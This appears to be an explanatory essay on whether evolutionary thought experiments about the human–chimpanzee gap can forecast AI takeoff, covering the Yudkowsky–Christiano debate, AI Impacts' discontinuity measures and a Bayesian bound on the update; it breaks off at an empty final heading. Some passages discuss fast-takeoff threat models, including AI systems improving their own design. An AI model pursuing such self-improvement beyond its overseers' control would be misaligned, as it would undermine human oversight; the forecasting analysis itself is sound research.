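# Hypothetical-Evolution Thought Experiments in Forecasting: When Are They Reliable?

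## What are these thought experiments, and what are they used to forecast?

In a hypothetical-evolution thought experiment, a forecaster reasons from what evolution would have produced, and how abruptly, if it had selected for something else. These arguments appear mainly in a dispute among AI forecasters over whether AI will grow more capable along a fairly steady curve or leap at some point. Both sides start from the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages, which happened only about six million years ago by common estimates. Since then, humans have developed farming, writing and physics and come to dominate the planet, while chimpanzees still live in African forests. Some forecasters reason that if so little evolution produced such a large change, a little more work on AI might one day produce a comparable one.

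This large gain over other apes in a short time is the human jump. The physical changes behind it look modest by comparison. According to Scientific American's *An Unlikely Ascendancy*, a flattened human cortex would cover four sheets of letter paper and a chimpanzee's would cover one. The article also gives the biologist E. O. Wilson's estimate that the brain grew by a tablespoonful every 100,000 years from about two million to 250,000 years ago. A fourfold difference in cortex is not trivial, but the difference between a termite-fishing stick and a space programme is far greater.

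### From apes to AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the dangers of advanced AI, drew the inference in a series of blog posts in late 2008, during a long exchange with the economist Robin Hanson. One of them, *Surprised by Brains* (2008), is a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic who have watched the history of the universe without meeting an intelligence, and are arguing about what the first talking hominids might do. The Skeptic argues that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with these hominids, and so should be about 95% as good at trading ideas. The Believer replies that there might be "discontinuous returns on brain complexity", and offers several possible reasons without favouring any: learning might compound during childhood, cognition might have a critical threshold, or the hominids might have started down a steep slope that the chimpanzees had not reached. When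 a reader objected that this was a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed, and said its main point was to show how surprising intelligence would have seemed beforehand.

A day later, Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) called human brains "effectively discontinuous" with chimpanzee brains and guessed at the mechanism. Modelling other apes led to better self-modelling, which supported language, which gave rise to politics, which favored those who could outwit their rivals, and so on. Selection need not have grown stronger at any point, since each improvement made the next one reachable. He noted that he had a sample size of one. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) states the inference most directly, saying that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence, as if a machine became far more powerful once someone added the last gear.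 He hedged deliberately, writing that a few million years leaves room for much complex adaptation, so the gap might be the sum of many changes, and that the comparison might not apply to AIs that programmers build.

Ten years later, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, listed the argument as "hominid variation" in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a catalogue of reasons to expect a jump. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of what people can. Grace (2018) introduced the catalogue in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, writing that she found none of the reasons very compelling but suspected she was missing something, because many people who had thought about the question disagreed with her.

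Put together from these sources, with the tacit steps filled in, the inference goes like this:

1. Humans are vastly more successful than other apes at technology, science and control of their surroundings.
2. In evolutionary terms humans and other apes are close: a few million years apart, with most of their genes in common.
3. So somewhere on the way to human-level ability, a modest amount of evolutionary change brought a very large gain.
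4. The gain was so large because of the capability landscape, that is, because of how capability varies across possible designs for a mind. It was not a quirk of how evolution happened to move through that landscape.
5. AI developers are searching the same landscape, or one much like it.
6. So AI, too, may make a very large gain from a modest change.

Few people dispute the natural history. The claim about the landscape is the part of the argument most open to challenge, and AI Impacts' version omits it, going straight from what happened in evolution to what may happen in AI research. Yudkowsky states the claim in *Hard Takeoff*, where he attributes the leap to "a natural feature of the solution space". He also describes how it could be false. If the decisive change in our ancestors was one of motivation, and more curious individuals began to use the brains they already had in new ways, he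 says we should not expect the same jump in AI. We should instead expect AI to become effective at an earlier stage than evolutionary history would suggest.

In a later variant of the argument, evolution built human brains slowly, and the jump came afterward, when people gained capabilities by learning and passing on what they learned, far faster than evolution could have added them. On this view, AI training will likewise produce something inside the model that improves much faster than the training process itself. Pope describes this variant in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* in order to reject it. The earlier version places the jump in the making of the brains, so an argument for one version does not automatically support the other.

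### What natural selection selects

Natural selection requires only that individuals in a population differ, that they pass some of their differences on to their offspring, and that some of those differences affect how many offspring they leave. Variants that leave more copies of themselves become more common. Yudkowsky's *An Alien God* (2007) illustrates this with foxes and rabbits. Genes that make foxes better hunters spread among foxes, and genes that make rabbits better at escaping spread among rabbits, so the two processes work against each other without anyone directing them. Biologists call an individual's reproductive success its fitness. A refinement, inclusive fitness, also counts the individual's effect on the reproduction of relatives, who carry many of the same genes.

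The selection target is the trait or outcome that decides which variants reproduce or are kept. A dog breeder who mates only the fastest animals in each litter has made speed the target. If the dogs' chests also deepen over the generations, chest depth is a side-effect trait, because it changed without anyone selecting for it. In the wild, the target outcome is always reproduction, but the traits that contribute to it depend on where and how the animal lives. Thick fur, for example, can help an animal reproduce in a cold climate but hinder it in a hot one. Evolution therefore always selects for fitness but selects for different traits at different times, and some of the argument about the human jump comes from people emphasising one of these facts over the other.

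Natural selection also has no foresight. As Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) explains, it works only through a trait's actual consequences, whereas a human theorist can imagine consequences that have not happened yet. A mutation might, given enough further changes, lead to writing and medicine, but for now leave its carriers with 1% fewer offspring than their neighbours. In a large population, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers would fall by 1% each generation, to about a 150th of its original value after 500 generations. For an ape that is roughly 12,000 years, a short time in evolution. The eventual benefit would do nothing to slow this decline. A breeder who knew about the benefit could keep the carriers anyway, and this difference between a breeder and nature makes the thought experiments persuasive.

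### Jumps and takeoffs

A "jump" in AI can be understood as what AI Impacts calls a discontinuity, an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what one would expect from extrapolating the past. AI Impacts measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. It gives the example of computer chess, where the best program's rating rose in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of progress at previous rates. These estimates depend on judgement about how to draw the earlier trend. *Historic trends in chess AI*, a later AI Impacts analysis of the same ratings, found a four-year discontinuity and dated it to 2008.

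The size of a discontinuity, in years, is the improvement divided by the old yearly rate, minus the years that actually passed. In an example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by two a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 100 years minus the five that passed, or 95 years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* classes discontinuities of 10 to 100 years as moderate and anything above that as large, so the chess jump is small.

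This yardstick gives awkward results for the human jump. Measured by brain volume, growth looks steady, at a tablespoonful every 100,000 years. Measured by something like "machines with many moving parts", apes had made no progress for millions of years, so the old rate is zero and the jump is infinitely large. AI Impacts leaves such cases out of its count because every measure goes from zero to something once. The first scooter, for example, was an infinite increase in the number of scooters. Whether human evolution was discontinuous depends heavily on what one measures, and the people who call it discontinuous have seldom named a measure. The catalogue makes the more careful claim that evolution produced a discontinuity "in returns, if not in intelligence itself".

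Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having limited effects on the world to having transformative ones. AI Impacts reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration: a slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, preferred to define them by economic growth. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slow takeoff is more likely, meaning that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins, because otherwise any four years ending with the year of doubling would meet the definition.

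Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. The world economy usually grows by about 3% a year, a rate at which doubling takes more than twenty years. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be an upheaval unprecedented in modern times. It is slow only in the sense that very fast growth would give some warning before even faster growth. History has mostly followed this pattern. AI Impacts looked for exceptions, in which world output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long, and found none more recent than the fourth millennium BC.

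"Fast" and "discontinuous" are therefore different properties. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size follows a smooth exponential curve however high the growth rate, so each point can be predicted from the earlier ones. Similarly, AI Impacts notes that an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the work of improving AI, could be very quick without strictly being a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last. Even if progress is continuous throughout, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives about a 15% chance that AI will go from being able to automate 20% of economic tasks to being able to automate all of them in less than a year, and about a 60% chance that this will take less than five years. A discontinuity can also occur without making the world change any faster, as the chess programs of 2007 show.

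*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposes the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because people keep mistaking a claim about the shape of the curve for a claim about dates. The human jump is evidence about shape, if it is evidence of anything. Shape matters because, as AI Impacts notes, a sudden advance makes it easier for one party to gain a decisive lead over everyone else, and for a single deployment of a single system to determine the outcome.

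### Breeding monkeys for civilisation

In response to the human jump, Christiano argues that evolution was not selecting for the things humans turned out to be good at, and that AI developers will be. His argument includes the counterfactual claim that human abilities would have risen much less abruptly if evolution had been selecting for them all along.

Richard Ngo (2020) examined that claim in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, and in the discussion below the post he offered a thought experiment that makes it easier to picture. Suppose someone bred animals like monkeys, selecting in every generation the ones that seemed to be making the most progress towards building a technological civilisation, until they succeeded. Ngo asked whether their progress would be much more continuous than ours was, or about the same. He thought Christiano would say much more continuous, but Ngo leaned slightly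 towards about the same. He chose monkeys rather than chimpanzees because evolution might already have "locked in" a sharp jump by the time it produced chimpanzees, and later breeding could not smooth out that jump.

The setup is useful because it changes only the selection target and leaves heredity and mutation as they are. If the bred monkeys would have progressed steadily, then our own history was abrupt because of what evolution was selecting for, and that abruptness is little evidence about the capability landscape. If they would still have made little progress for a long time and then advanced rapidly, the abruptness comes from the landscape itself, and anyone else who crosses it, including AI developers, has some reason to expect the same pattern. Ngo's general question was whether aiming more directly at civilisation makes progress towards it more continuous.

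The thought experiment doesn't specify how the breeders recognise progress towards a technological civilisation in monkeys that have no technology, how hard they select, or what measure "continuous" applies to. It isn't clear what they would look for in the first thousand generations, or whether two breeders would pick the same monkeys. People can therefore disagree about the outcome simply because they imagine different breeders. Someone who imagines breeders rewarding every small sign of tool use will picture steady progress, while someone who imagines them waiting for the first working furnace will picture a very long wait and then a sudden jump.

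This debate conflates three claims that need different kinds of evidence. The first is that human abilities rose abruptly, on some stated measure, after the split from chimpanzees. Fossils, artefacts and comparisons with living apes bear on that. The second is about what would have happened under a different selection target. No record of that exists, so support has to come from theory or from cases in which somebody really did change what was being selected. The third is about what will happen in AI. The truth of one claim does not settle the others. A palaeontologist could show that the human jump was real without showing how monkeys would have evolved under a different target, and those monkeys could improve as smoothly as Christiano supposes while AI still advances abruptly. Ngo also separates evolution from AI, noting that even if evolution did overlook something simple and important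 for a long time, AI researchers may overlook things too.

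## Does it matter that evolution was not selecting for intelligence?

Christiano explains the jump in human intelligence with a general claim about optimisation. When a process keeps the variants that score best on some measure, scores on that measure tend to rise in small steps, but scores on other measures can change in almost any way, including rising sharply. He thinks the same is true of human technology, where the things engineers are trying to improve get better slowly and rapid changes are common in features nobody is optimising.

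This might be true because selection uses up easy gains as they appear. Suppose ten small changes to a crane would each add ten points to its lifting strength and nothing to its speed. Engineers who want strength adopt each change when they find it, so strength rises ten points at a time, while engineers who want speed have no reason to adopt any of them. If the second group's customers then start asking for strength, those engineers can make all ten changes in one season, and strength jumps by a hundred points even though no single change was remarkable. The example assumes that each change helps on its own. If the ten worked only as a complete set, strength would stay flat and then jump even for engineers who had wanted it from the start, so the argument depends heavily on how often gains in capability require a complete set of changes.

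Christiano then applies the claim to apes, in a passage that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length. The things a chimpanzee must do to survive and breed have little in common with designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture. There is some overlap, or evolution would never have produced humans. But he thinks the overlap is small enough that simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at these things, even though evolution would not have favoured those changes. On this account, once our ancestors began to profit from learning and toolmaking, selection started to act on abilities it had not acted on before, and the easy improvements were all still available.

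The last step concerns AI developers, who want useful systems and will continue to want them. Usefulness should therefore be selected for from the start and rise fairly smoothly. This depends on developers actually selecting for usefulness, which is a separate question. Christiano doesn't expect the AI field as a whole to switch suddenly from ignoring a valuable ability to pursuing it, but he notes that something similar often happens on a smaller scale, while an algorithm is training a single system.

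One objection is that evolution always selects for fitness, and humans have done extremely well by that standard. Christiano replies that evolution lacks foresight and that human intelligence mostly benefited groups, while selection acts on individuals, who gain almost nothing from passing their knowledge on to the next generation. Evolution was therefore optimising for something quite different from human dominance of the planet.

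He concludes only that the human case tells us little about whether AI progress will be continuous. The evidence for smooth progress comes instead from the record of other technologies. He thinks the human jump is more simply explained by evolution and engineers optimising for different things than by intelligence being unlike those technologies. He also points out that the prior probability of this explanation limits how much anyone should update on the jump.

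The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes the resources evolution left unused as an overhang, meaning they build up until one missing element lets them take effect at once. He compares this to a company that has never had a sales department. Its engineers design better and better products, but it sells almost none of them until the chief executive finally sets up a sales department. Sales then go from near zero to millions overnight, and from outside it would look as if the company had suddenly become far more capable. Alexander argues that this can happen only under a chief executive who is strangely uninterested in profit, and that AI companies don't have that kind of chief executive.

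### Chimp-sized brains

AI Impacts argues by the same reasoning that if human-like success came late only because evolution wasn't selecting for it, then someone who did select for it could probably produce agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that were human-like but somewhat worse. Useful intermediates between ape and human would then be possible, even though evolution didn't produce them.

AI Impacts offers no separate evidence that such agents are possible, so anyone who finds even a bad chimp-brained engineer absurd has a reason to doubt that the selection target explains the whole jump. If such an engineer does seem plausible, we should expect AI to become useful in the same way, while its underlying design is still fairly crude.

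AI Impacts also questions whether there was a jump on the measure evolution was selecting for, which it describes as short-term ability to prosper physically and socially. It isn't clear that humans outdo earlier hominids on that measure by more than those hominids outdid less optimised animals. If there was no jump, that would fit Christiano's account, but the claim is hard to test without a way to score an extinct hominid's social success.

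Humans may also owe their success less to vastly better individual minds than to language and other ways of pooling knowledge. AI Impacts lists some findings that could revive the argument for a jump in intelligence. Researchers would need to know whether individual humans are radically better than apes on particular cognitive measures, whether evolution could have been selecting for those abilities, perhaps indirectly, and how much of our success comes from individual ability rather than from sharing innovations. If most of it comes from sharing, comparing one human brain with one chimpanzee brain is a poor guide to what one improved AI system could do.

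### "Not trying" or "trying badly"?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended Christiano's argument in the discussion below Ngo's post. He imagined someone who wants to become a great physicist and spends years studying physics, learning a lot of mathematics along the way. This person later wants to do research in general relativity, so they study abstract algebra to understand tensors better, and they learn it much faster than a typical beginner would. A graph of their algebra ability would show a sharp discontinuity, while one of their physics ability would show nothing unusual. If they had started with algebra, the algebra graph would have been smooth too.

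Shah thought it would be odd to call the student's late start on algebra an oversight, or a weird path through the possible subjects, because the student was studying something else. Similarly, he argued, evolution was selecting for reproductive fitness, not for the beginnings of culture.

The illustration shows that a jump on one measure needn't reflect a jump in whatever was being optimised. But it relies on our already knowing that there is a gradual route to the level the physicist jumps to, since plenty of algebraists have reached it by ordinary study. People disagree about whether there is a gradual route to human intelligence.

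Ngo had described Christiano as claiming that evolution was discontinuous because it was "dumb in certain ways", much as AI researchers may be when they overlook things. Shah objected that evolution wasn't trying to produce intelligence at all. He would have preferred to drop words like "trying" and "dumb" and talk only about what is and isn't selected for.

Ngo thought one could equally say that evolution wasn't optimising for culture or that it was optimising for fitness badly, since culture eventually turned out to be very useful for fitness. Christiano had described it both ways. Shah agreed that neither description was false but found the second useless for prediction, because humans are much better than evolution at optimising for the long term.

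The two descriptions suggest different forecasts. If the jump happened because evolution is a poor optimiser, the forecast depends on how good AI developers are, and they have missed things before. Their skill matters much less if the jump happened because evolution was selecting for something other than intelligence. Shah said he would expect a continuous takeoff even if developers were as dumb as evolution, provided they kept evaluating AI systems by their usefulness.

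Shah also raised a factual question with Ngo: if a monkey had a mutation that gave it a little proto-culture, would it have more children? Ngo took Christiano's argument to imply that many species, including chimpanzees, would have benefited from proto-culture in ways that evolution had not been selecting for. Shah doubted that proto-culture would have helped an individual animal reproduce, and he denied that the argument implied it would. It is fair to describe evolution as "optimising badly" if such monkeys would have had more offspring and the trait still failed to spread. But if they would have had no more offspring than their neighbours, evolution was not selecting for culture, and the description does not apply.

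### Yudkowsky's reply

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of an online conversation, Yudkowsky responds to *Takeoff speeds* section by section. He first disputes Christiano's explanation that chimpanzees are nearly useless because nothing optimised them to be useful. Yudkowsky says they are nearly useless because they aren't general. To build a nuclear plant, a species has to master physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that none of its ancestors ever encountered, and natural selection would never have trained an animal in each of these separately. Yudkowsky finds it remarkable that humans can do all of it with brains that evolved for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans.

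He then concedes part of Christiano's case. Evolution wasn't optimising chimpanzees or humans for generality, and humans "just wandered into" a part of the design space where abilities generalise widely. So generality should follow an at least somewhat different curve when people are aiming for it. He thought this was already visible in 2021. He considered the game-playing system MuZero and the language model GPT-3 stupider than a chimpanzee but able to cover a wide range of tasks, because in training they memorise shallow patterns from far more data than any animal sees. In a sense, he said, this made them more general than an organism at a similar stage of cognitive evolution.

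Yudkowsky rejects the next step. As he reconstructs the argument, the jump happened while evolution was doing one thing, and developers will be doing another, so it may go differently this time. The conclusion is that smooth progress remains the default expectation. He calls this an argument from ignorance. Different circumstances may well lead to a different curve, but we can't tell from that which curve to expect. He imagines a mirror-image essay that assumes fast takeoff by default, shows that each argument for slow takeoff might fail, and concludes that fast takeoff is still the default.

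This is partly fair. Christiano does have a reason for his default, because sudden jumps are rare in technology. When AI Impacts compiled its catalogue, it had verified only about five discontinuities larger than ten years' worth of progress, so his default rests on a base rate and not just on ignorance. But discounting the evidence from apes doesn't strengthen that base rate, and it leaves open whether AI belongs with the technologies that AI Impacts counted. Yudkowsky prefers to compare AI with inventions whose near-predecessors achieved very little. He says nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% of its transactions. He picked such cases because they fit, so they show that a precursor with most of the technology can have very little of the impact, but not how often that happens.

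His more important point is that we aren't ignorant, because we know that humans evolved. Natural selection works by adding genes, and not too many of them, yet humans gained abilities in a huge number of domains at once compared with chimpanzees. So adding a modest number of genes to a chimp-like design must be able to produce something that generalises much more widely. In his phrase, there are places in design space where you "move a bump and get a lump of capability".

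The selection target doesn't undermine this, because a design that evolution found is possible regardless of what evolution was selecting for. A commenter on *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, an earlier response to Christiano, argued similarly that if evolution stumbled on intelligence while optimising for something else, people can stumble on it too, especially if they are looking for it.

Yudkowsky also makes a stronger claim, with much weaker support. He says evolution's path didn't pass through creatures that generalised 95% as well as humans and had a tenth of the impact, and he attributes this to how the underlying cognitive technology works, not to what evolution was selecting for. This contradicts Christiano's explanation without refuting it, and the appearance of humans can't settle the disagreement because both accounts predict it. There were also intermediate hominids, and the gap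 between humans and chimpanzees looks so clean today partly because the species in between are extinct. Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that *Homo erectus* probably had language, though not mathematics, and reached most of the Old World without dominating it as modern humans do. Yudkowsky himself calls *Homo erectus* "a slightly worse human".

Yudkowsky is more cautious about the path AI will take. He says a different cognitive technology might pass through useful intermediate stages, and that the training methods behind language models lean somewhat in that direction. He also finds it "very plausibly true" that the first AI to become universal (roughly, able to keep learning without a fixed ceiling) will be weaker than a human. Christiano expects this because he thinks developers will want universality early and will accept slow or expensive systems to get it. But Yudkowsky denies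 that a weak start guarantees years of gradual change afterwards. Someone could use a hundred times as much computing power on that first system, and it might already have abilities that no early hominid had, such as writing code.

Yudkowsky suggested that the system that ends the world might be the first to find "the real core of generality", or the first to pass a critical threshold. Christiano said he didn't accept any of those models and would love to bet against them.

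### Reading the fossil and genetic record

In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky complained that the conversation was shallow compared with his earlier work in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), which proposed treating the question as one about returns on investment. The investment was millions of years of optimisation by natural selection, and the return was cognitive ability. Many curves could relate the two, and the fossil and genetic record might rule some of them out. A forecaster who works this way looks for limits on how hard it is to improve a mind, then asks how the remaining curves would apply to AI, and doesn't have to argue that AI developers resemble evolution.

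Brain size gives one such limit. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, so five million years of improvement took far less than a hundredfold increase in hardware. This is evidence against theories in which each modest gain in intelligence requires exponentially more computing power.

We can infer a little more from the brain's energy use. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking had little value, or extra neurons added little thinking, selection should have favored using less energy and left our ancestors with smaller brains. Their brains grew, so better neural algorithms must have made it more worthwhile to put energy into brains. Economists know this pattern from lighting, where cheaper light can lead people to spend more on it in total.

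Suppose carriers of a mutation leave on average 1 + *s* offspring for every one that others leave. According to population genetics, the mutation has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of *N* it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. With a 3% advantage and a population of 500,000, that is a 6% chance and about 875 generations. If the advantage were a hundred times smaller, the chance would fall to 0.06% and the time would rise to about 87,500 generations, out of the few hundred thousand that separate us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees. If a lineage's cognitive improvements had become that much less valuable, its cognition would almost have stopped improving. Hominid brains kept changing, so individual improvements must have continued to give a reasonably large reproductive advantage.

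Yudkowsky also compares species. If each step had been much harder than the last, the leading species should have slowed down and the others should have gained on them, and chimpanzees might have had a simple protolanguage by now. Instead, one species is far ahead. He also argues that this part of the record isn't distorted much by the fact that we can only observe a history that produced us. Because intelligent observers exist only where intelligence evolved, our history may include some wildly improbable steps. But such steps should be spread across the planet's whole history, and the period from *Australopithecus*, an early hominid genus, to *Homo sapiens* is too short to plausibly contain one.

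These bounds are useful, but most of them are bounds on fitness. The genetic argument shows that smarter hominids kept having more surviving offspring, but not how much smarter each mutation made them. Yudkowsky grants an exception for runaway sexual selection, where a tiny cognitive gain can bring a large reproductive reward because everyone wants to mate with whoever seems cleverest. The same gain would bring no such extra reward to an AI trying to solve a biochemistry problem.

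Yudkowsky's 2013 argument is also in tension with his 2021 claim that a small change to the brain produced a large gain in ability. In 2013 he thought that selection on hominid brains had almost certainly intensified, perhaps by a great deal, because competition between humans depends on brains far more than competition between scorpions does. If so, he wrote, the main thing to suspect is that a lot of optimisation produced a large cognitive gap at merely linear returns. That is quite close to Christiano's story, in which selection began to act on a neglected ability and improved it quickly. It doesn't require a small change to have a large effect. The two views can be partly reconciled, because interdependent genes have to spread one after another, and there wasn't time to build a wholly new organ. Human brains do look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains. But "small" then means small compared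 with the whole evolution of brains, and it could still cover a very large number of changes.

So the record supports the claim that returns were not sharply diminishing on the way to humans, but it gives much weaker support to a threshold. Yudkowsky's forecast of a very fast takeoff needs a further premise, that AI systems will be able to use their abilities to improve their own design, which humans could never do with their brains. That premise doesn't depend on what evolution was selecting for, so it would not be weakened if Christiano were right about chimpanzees.

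Yudkowsky also tried to connect evolutionary difficulty with engineering difficulty. He compared human intelligence to icing on a chimpanzee cake, and said he would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an equivalent of *Homo erectus* and then ninety more to reach *Homo sapiens*, because evolution covered the second stretch much faster than the first and most of the brain was already in place. If that happened, he would conclude that engineers had matched *Homo erectus* without building anything like one. By 2021 he was describing real AI systems in somewhat similar terms, as broad, shallow and unlike any animal, which makes the inference from the order of evolution's steps look less secure than it did in 2013.

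Yudkowsky presented the project as an open problem. Each theorist would first write down their growth curves and say which observations would refute them. Others could then combine the curves in a common model and eventually calculate the probability of different outcomes. He expected this to yield a few crude yes-or-no answers at best. Alexander thinks someone committed to this method should stop using chimpanzees as an analogy, which Yudkowsky still does "quite a lot". Alexander says Christiano persuaded him not to put much weight on the comparison. The criticism is fair when Yudkowsky simply lists humans and chimpanzees alongside Bitcoin and the Wright brothers. It applies less to the energy and genetics arguments, which use our ancestors as data.

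### The design, the path and the speed

Much of this dispute is easier to follow if one separates the claim that a design exists from claims about how to reach it and how quickly anyone does.

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree more than their tone suggests that a modest change to a chimp-like brain could greatly increase its abilities. Yudkowsky insists that some such change produces very wide generality. Christiano's argument needs something similar, because if no simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at technology and culture, evolution had no overhang to exploit. The jump in human abilities is good evidence that such a change exists, whatever evolution was selecting for. But the change was to an animal that already had a chimpanzee's perception, memory and social skills, so it doesn't show that a modest change would produce a similar jump in an AI system without them.

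The selection target matters most for claims about the path. Evolution took one path, and for most of it, evolution was not selecting for technological ability. Christiano gives a good reason to think a different target would have produced a different path, and Yudkowsky accepts that it would look somewhat different, but neither has shown what it would look like. If AI Impacts' chimp-brained agents are possible, they would be intermediate stages on a gradual path.

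Pope gives a reason to distrust evolution's path that does not depend on what evolution was selecting for. The animals of each generation collectively take many billions of learning steps, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die, and only a slight shift in inherited traits survives. A species that began to pass on its knowledge would quickly outpace the others even if evolution had been selecting for intelligence the whole time. If this was the main cause of humans' sudden advance, selecting for a different target might have made progress more gradual only by leading animals to pass on their knowledge sooner.

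Comparisons with apes give the least support to claims about speed. Alexander tries a conversion, which he admits is very forced. If the relevant evolutionary history began 500 million years ago and AI began in 1955, then the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans correspond to about one year of AI research. Counting from the origin of life, nearly four billion years ago, they would correspond to about six weeks. Biology gives no basis for choosing between these starting points, or for assuming that the two histories run at proportional speeds.

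Knowing that a path consists of small steps isn't enough to predict how fast progress along it will be. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking bricks of uranium and graphite. The reaction's behavior depended on the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. Below one, the reaction levelled off. At 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes, slowly enough to control, because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 by themselves, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The builders could have gone from a reaction that levelled off to one that doubled this fast by adding more of the same bricks. Christiano replied, in a conversation with Yudkowsky, that if some AI could take off in a day, an earlier one could have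 taken off in a month, and would have done so first. His argument depends on how long developers spend with systems just short of the fastest kind, which depends on how quickly they improve them and whether they use the earlier ones.

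## How far should the human jump move a forecast?

Christiano remarks that the prior probability of his explanation limits the update, and this follows from elementary probability theory. Working through the calculation turns a vague dispute about apes into one about a few numbers, which people can at least compare.

A Bayes factor measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over a rival. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Suppose 90% of people with some illness have a rash, and so do 30% of people without it. A rash then has a Bayes factor of 3 in favour of the illness. If one patient in five has the illness, the starting odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, so the rash raises the probability of illness from 20% to about 43%.

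### The ceiling on the update

The human jump is evidence about whether the capability landscape is jumpy or smooth. The landscape is jumpy if capability would rise abruptly even in a lineage that selection had always pushed towards it, and smooth if the rise would be gradual. A smooth landscape can still produce a jump if selection starts to favour technology and culture only after a long period of not favouring them, which is Christiano's explanation. We write *s* for the probability of this change in selection given a smooth landscape, and assume for now that the change would make a jump nearly certain.

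The probability of a jump on a smooth landscape is then at least *s*, because the story alone contributes that much and any other explanation can only add to it. On a jumpy landscape the probability of a jump can't exceed 1. Dividing one by the other gives the bound:

P(jump | jumpy) / P(jump | smooth) ≤ 1/*s*

If *s* = 0.3, the Bayes factor is at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3. For someone who gave a jumpy landscape a 20% chance before considering the human jump, the odds rise from 1 to 4 to at most 0.83 to 1, a probability of about 45%. They can't go higher based on the jump alone without contradicting their own estimates, however large the difference between chimpanzees and humans seems.

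The story might also be true without producing a jump. For example, selection might have turned to culture so gradually that the change took fifty million years. If a jump has only a 50% chance when the story is true, the story contributes 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to the probability of a jump on a smooth landscape. The upper limit on the factor then rises from 3.3 to 6.7, and the highest possible posterior is about 63%. The table shows how the result changes with *s*, starting from a prior of 20%.

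| *s* | Largest factor if the story makes a jump certain | Highest posterior | Largest factor if the story gives a jump a 50% chance | Highest posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 83% | 40 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 71% | 20 | 83% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 45% | 6.7 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 33% | 4 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 24% | 2.5 | 38% |

These figures are upper limits, and more realistic assumptions lower them. Suppose *s* is 0.3 and the story makes a jump certain, but a smooth landscape has a 10% chance of producing a jump in some other way when the story is false. The factor falls to 2.7 and the posterior to 40%. If a jumpy landscape would also have produced a jump like ours only half the time, the factor falls to about 1.4 and the posterior to 25%, barely above the starting point.

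The factor won't fall below 1, though, as long as a jump is at least as likely on a jumpy landscape as on a smooth one. So Christiano's story can stop the human jump from being evidence for jumpiness, but it can't make the jump evidence for smoothness.

A change in someone's belief about the landscape should move their forecast about AI by a smaller amount. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of a discontinuity if the landscape is jumpy and a 10% chance if it is smooth. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the landscape is jumpy should forecast a 20% chance of a discontinuity. Raising the chance of a jumpy landscape to 45% raises the forecast only to about 33%. The forecast moves less because developers might find a gradual route across a jumpy landscape, or cause a jump of their own on a smooth one.

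### Was the story probable beforehand?

Yudkowsky doesn't dispute the arithmetic. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he quotes the sentence about the bound and replies that theories that "excuse away the few contradictory datapoints we have" often have poor priors. In the terms used here, he is arguing for a small *s*. If *s* is 0.05, the ceiling is 83%, and the bound is too loose to preserve a belief in smooth progress.

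He is right that people often invent a story after the fact that makes the evidence certain, then forget how many equally detailed stories they could have told. The relevant *s* is the probability someone would have given Christiano's story before learning how humans turned out, and it is too late to ask anyone for that estimate. People who already find the story convincing will probably overestimate it.

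But some parts of the story are more speculative than others. Hardly anyone denies that evolution spent most of animal history selecting for things other than technology. The doubtful parts are that many separate improvements were available and each helped on its own, and that selection began to favour them recently enough to use them up within a few million years. Someone who gives these three parts probabilities of 95%, 50% and 60%, each conditional on the ones before, gets an *s* of about 0.29. Lowering each of the doubtful parts to 20% gives an *s* of 0.04 and a ceiling of 87%. I don't know of any measurement that would settle these probabilities, so the bound is mostly useful for showing where people disagree.

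Besides the apes, Yudkowsky lists fission weapons and the Wright brothers as awkward cases for smooth progress. If two such cases each needed a separate explanation under smooth progress, and each explanation had a probability of 0.3, the ceilings on the likelihood ratio would multiply to about 11, which allows a posterior of up to 74%. This holds only if the explanations are independent, and a single one, such as that few people had worked on the problem before, might cover several cases. The calculation would also have to include all the technologies that improved gradually, each of which counts somewhat against a jumpy landscape.

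### Three verdicts

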